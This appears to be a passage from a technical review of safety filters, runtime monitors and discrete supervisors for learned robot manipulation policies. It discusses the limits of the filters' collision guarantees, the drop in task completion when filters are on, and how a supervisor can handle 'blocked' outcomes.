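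The networks may have had too little to learn from, since only 1,641 of their 46,202 training situations contained both safe and unsafe proposals. But even perfect ranking would often have failed to find a safe proposal. On the two main sets of tasks, none of the 64 proposals was safe at 43% and 44% of the decisions where the policy's first choice was unsafe. The filter then tried two fallback motions, lifting the arm straight up or up and away from the nearest object. Trying only these lifts whenever the first choice looked unsafe, with no ranking of proposals, came within 0.8 and 3.5 points of the full method's safety rate. This favours the Simplex approach, in which the response is fixed in advance and the monitor only determines when to use it. However, the lifts were not verified fallbacks, and the simulator still checked them before the robot used them.

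A real robot also cannot predict perfectly. A typical error of about 3 mm in object positions removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. The simulation took 5 to 8 seconds whenever it had to compare proposals, but the robot needs a decision every quarter of a second.

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) monitors whether the policy will succeed. A network, Q, estimates the lowest score the robot will reach in the rest of the task if it takes a given action and then follows its policy. The score combines three measures: whether the object is in the camera's view, whether the scene resembles the training data, and how well the gripper is placed for a grasp. When Q falls towards 0, the software changes the action in the direction that raises Q fastest.

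Ahmed and Begum ran the policy about 500 times per task in a simulated copy of the scene so they could see failures without breaking anything. About 40% of the runs failed. They also shaped Q during training so that it peaks at actions from successful runs and falls off around them. This directly addresses the ranking problem, but only near those actions. They call the resulting assurance empirical and limit it to objects within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their expected positions. For the glass robot, such a monitor could end a hopeless grasp before the timeout.

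### Why some collisions remain

VLPSA comes with a theorem that, under certain assumptions, neither the arm nor the object it holds will hit anything. The theorem assumes that the map includes every obstacle, that the joints follow the commanded speeds, and that the object stays rigidly fixed in the gripper inside its box. In simulation, 8.8% of episodes ended in a collision because an assumption failed.

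Wilkinson and colleagues give three causes for the collisions. Some obstacles were missing from the map because no camera saw them. Some objects slipped in the gripper after the grasp. In other cases, the simulator registered contact with an invisible outer shape larger than the visible object, and the resulting forces kept the joints from following their commands. The theorem also requires the system to start in the safe set, but an object resting on a table starts outside it because the object is touching the table when the gripper closes. Until the arm lifts the object clear, the inequality only pushes it back towards the safe set.

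Agarwal states that the reduction in collisions is an empirical result. The underlying theorem requires a stationary hazard, exact geometry and continuous control, and none of these conditions holds for the deployed filter. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model named the wrong object and the filter guarded that one instead. If the optimization has no solution, the filter executes the policy's original command, so the protection disappears when the constraints are hardest to satisfy. In one test condition, 22.44% of episodes counted as collisions when the filter used the cameras, and 18.43% still did when it was given the hazard's true shape and motion, so better perception would have prevented only a small part of the remaining collisions there.

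The glass meets the rigid-grasp condition only while the robot holds it firmly. If the glass slips, a filter that models it as part of the hand will apply its safety constraints to the wrong position.

### Filter and supervisor together

The supervisor refuses to start a carry when the grip is loose, so the filter runs only when its assumption about the grip holds, provided that the grip report is correct. The filter gives reason to believe that the arm stays clear of obstacles during the ten seconds of a carry, which the supervisor cannot do. In the transfer argument, the filter helps establish the contract of a single skill. It keeps no record of earlier events and does not represent whether a task is finished. It cannot require a tug before a carry, keep two robots from blocking each other over a tray, or detect that the robot has run out of skills that lead to D.

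The supervisor and the filter can also share information. VLPSA has to remove the target object from its map so that the filter doesn't stop the gripper from touching it. The software currently takes the target from the task description. A supervisor tracks which skill is running, so it could specify which contacts the filter should allow: the glass during a grasp, the table during a put-back, and nothing during a carry.

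*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for robots and vehicles in general. A Simplex layer protects the running system, and symbolic models and contracts determine what the layer should enforce. Tests supply the failure modes and thresholds for the layer's monitor. The paper is a research agenda and does not test a complete system.

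A filter can make the supervisor's problem solvable. In the doorway example, a supervisor that cannot force a stop cannot both keep the robot safe and let it deliver the glass. If a filter keeps the moving robot clear of people, the designer can replace "collision" in the model with a harmless ending, "blocked", in which the robot stands still holding the glass. The supervisor can then permit the carry without needing the power to force a stop. Safety now depends on the filter's assumptions that the sensors detect the bystander in time and that the bystander does not approach faster than the robot can get out of the way.

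The new ending is necessary because filters make skills fail. In Agarwal's test with stationary hazards, the share of episodes that avoided the hazard but did not finish the task rose from 1.50% to 21.94% with the five-ellipsoid filter. Wilkinson and colleagues saw the policy drift off its path and then try to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. The policy plans several movements at a time and receives no information about the filter's corrections until it plans again. Even then, its training data may not have included any examples of going around an obstacle.

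The one-dimensional filter shows how such a failure appears to the supervisor. Suppose a chair stands between the robot and the person, and the policy keeps commanding 0.4 metres per second towards it. The filter slows the robot more and more, so it creeps towards the 5 cm line without crossing it. Every command passes the safety test and nothing falls, but the carry never ends. The original plant has no event for this. The only possible event in CH is "delivered", so the model predicts a delivery that will not happen.

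A timeout can end the carry and report "blocked" as an uncontrollable event. If the robot can start another carry from where it stands, the event leads from CH back to H. The system stays safe and nonblocking, but a planner may repeatedly send the robot toward the same chair. The designer can count blocked carries and, after the second, permit only a different route or a call for help.

The filter may instead have pushed the arm into a posture from which the carry policy cannot start. "Blocked" then leads to a new state, and the robot needs a skill for leaving it, such as moving the arm back to a standard pose with the glass upright. Without such a skill, the robot cannot leave that state, and no safe nonblocking supervisor exists. A stop that waits for a person, like the rover's, needs a way to end for the same reason.

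Engineers also have to repeat their tests of each skill with the filter on. In one group of SafeLIBERO tasks, VLPSA reduced the share of completed tasks from 49.5% to 39.0%, although the policy's network was unchanged. The filter also changes where each skill ends, and therefore the states from which the next skill has to start.
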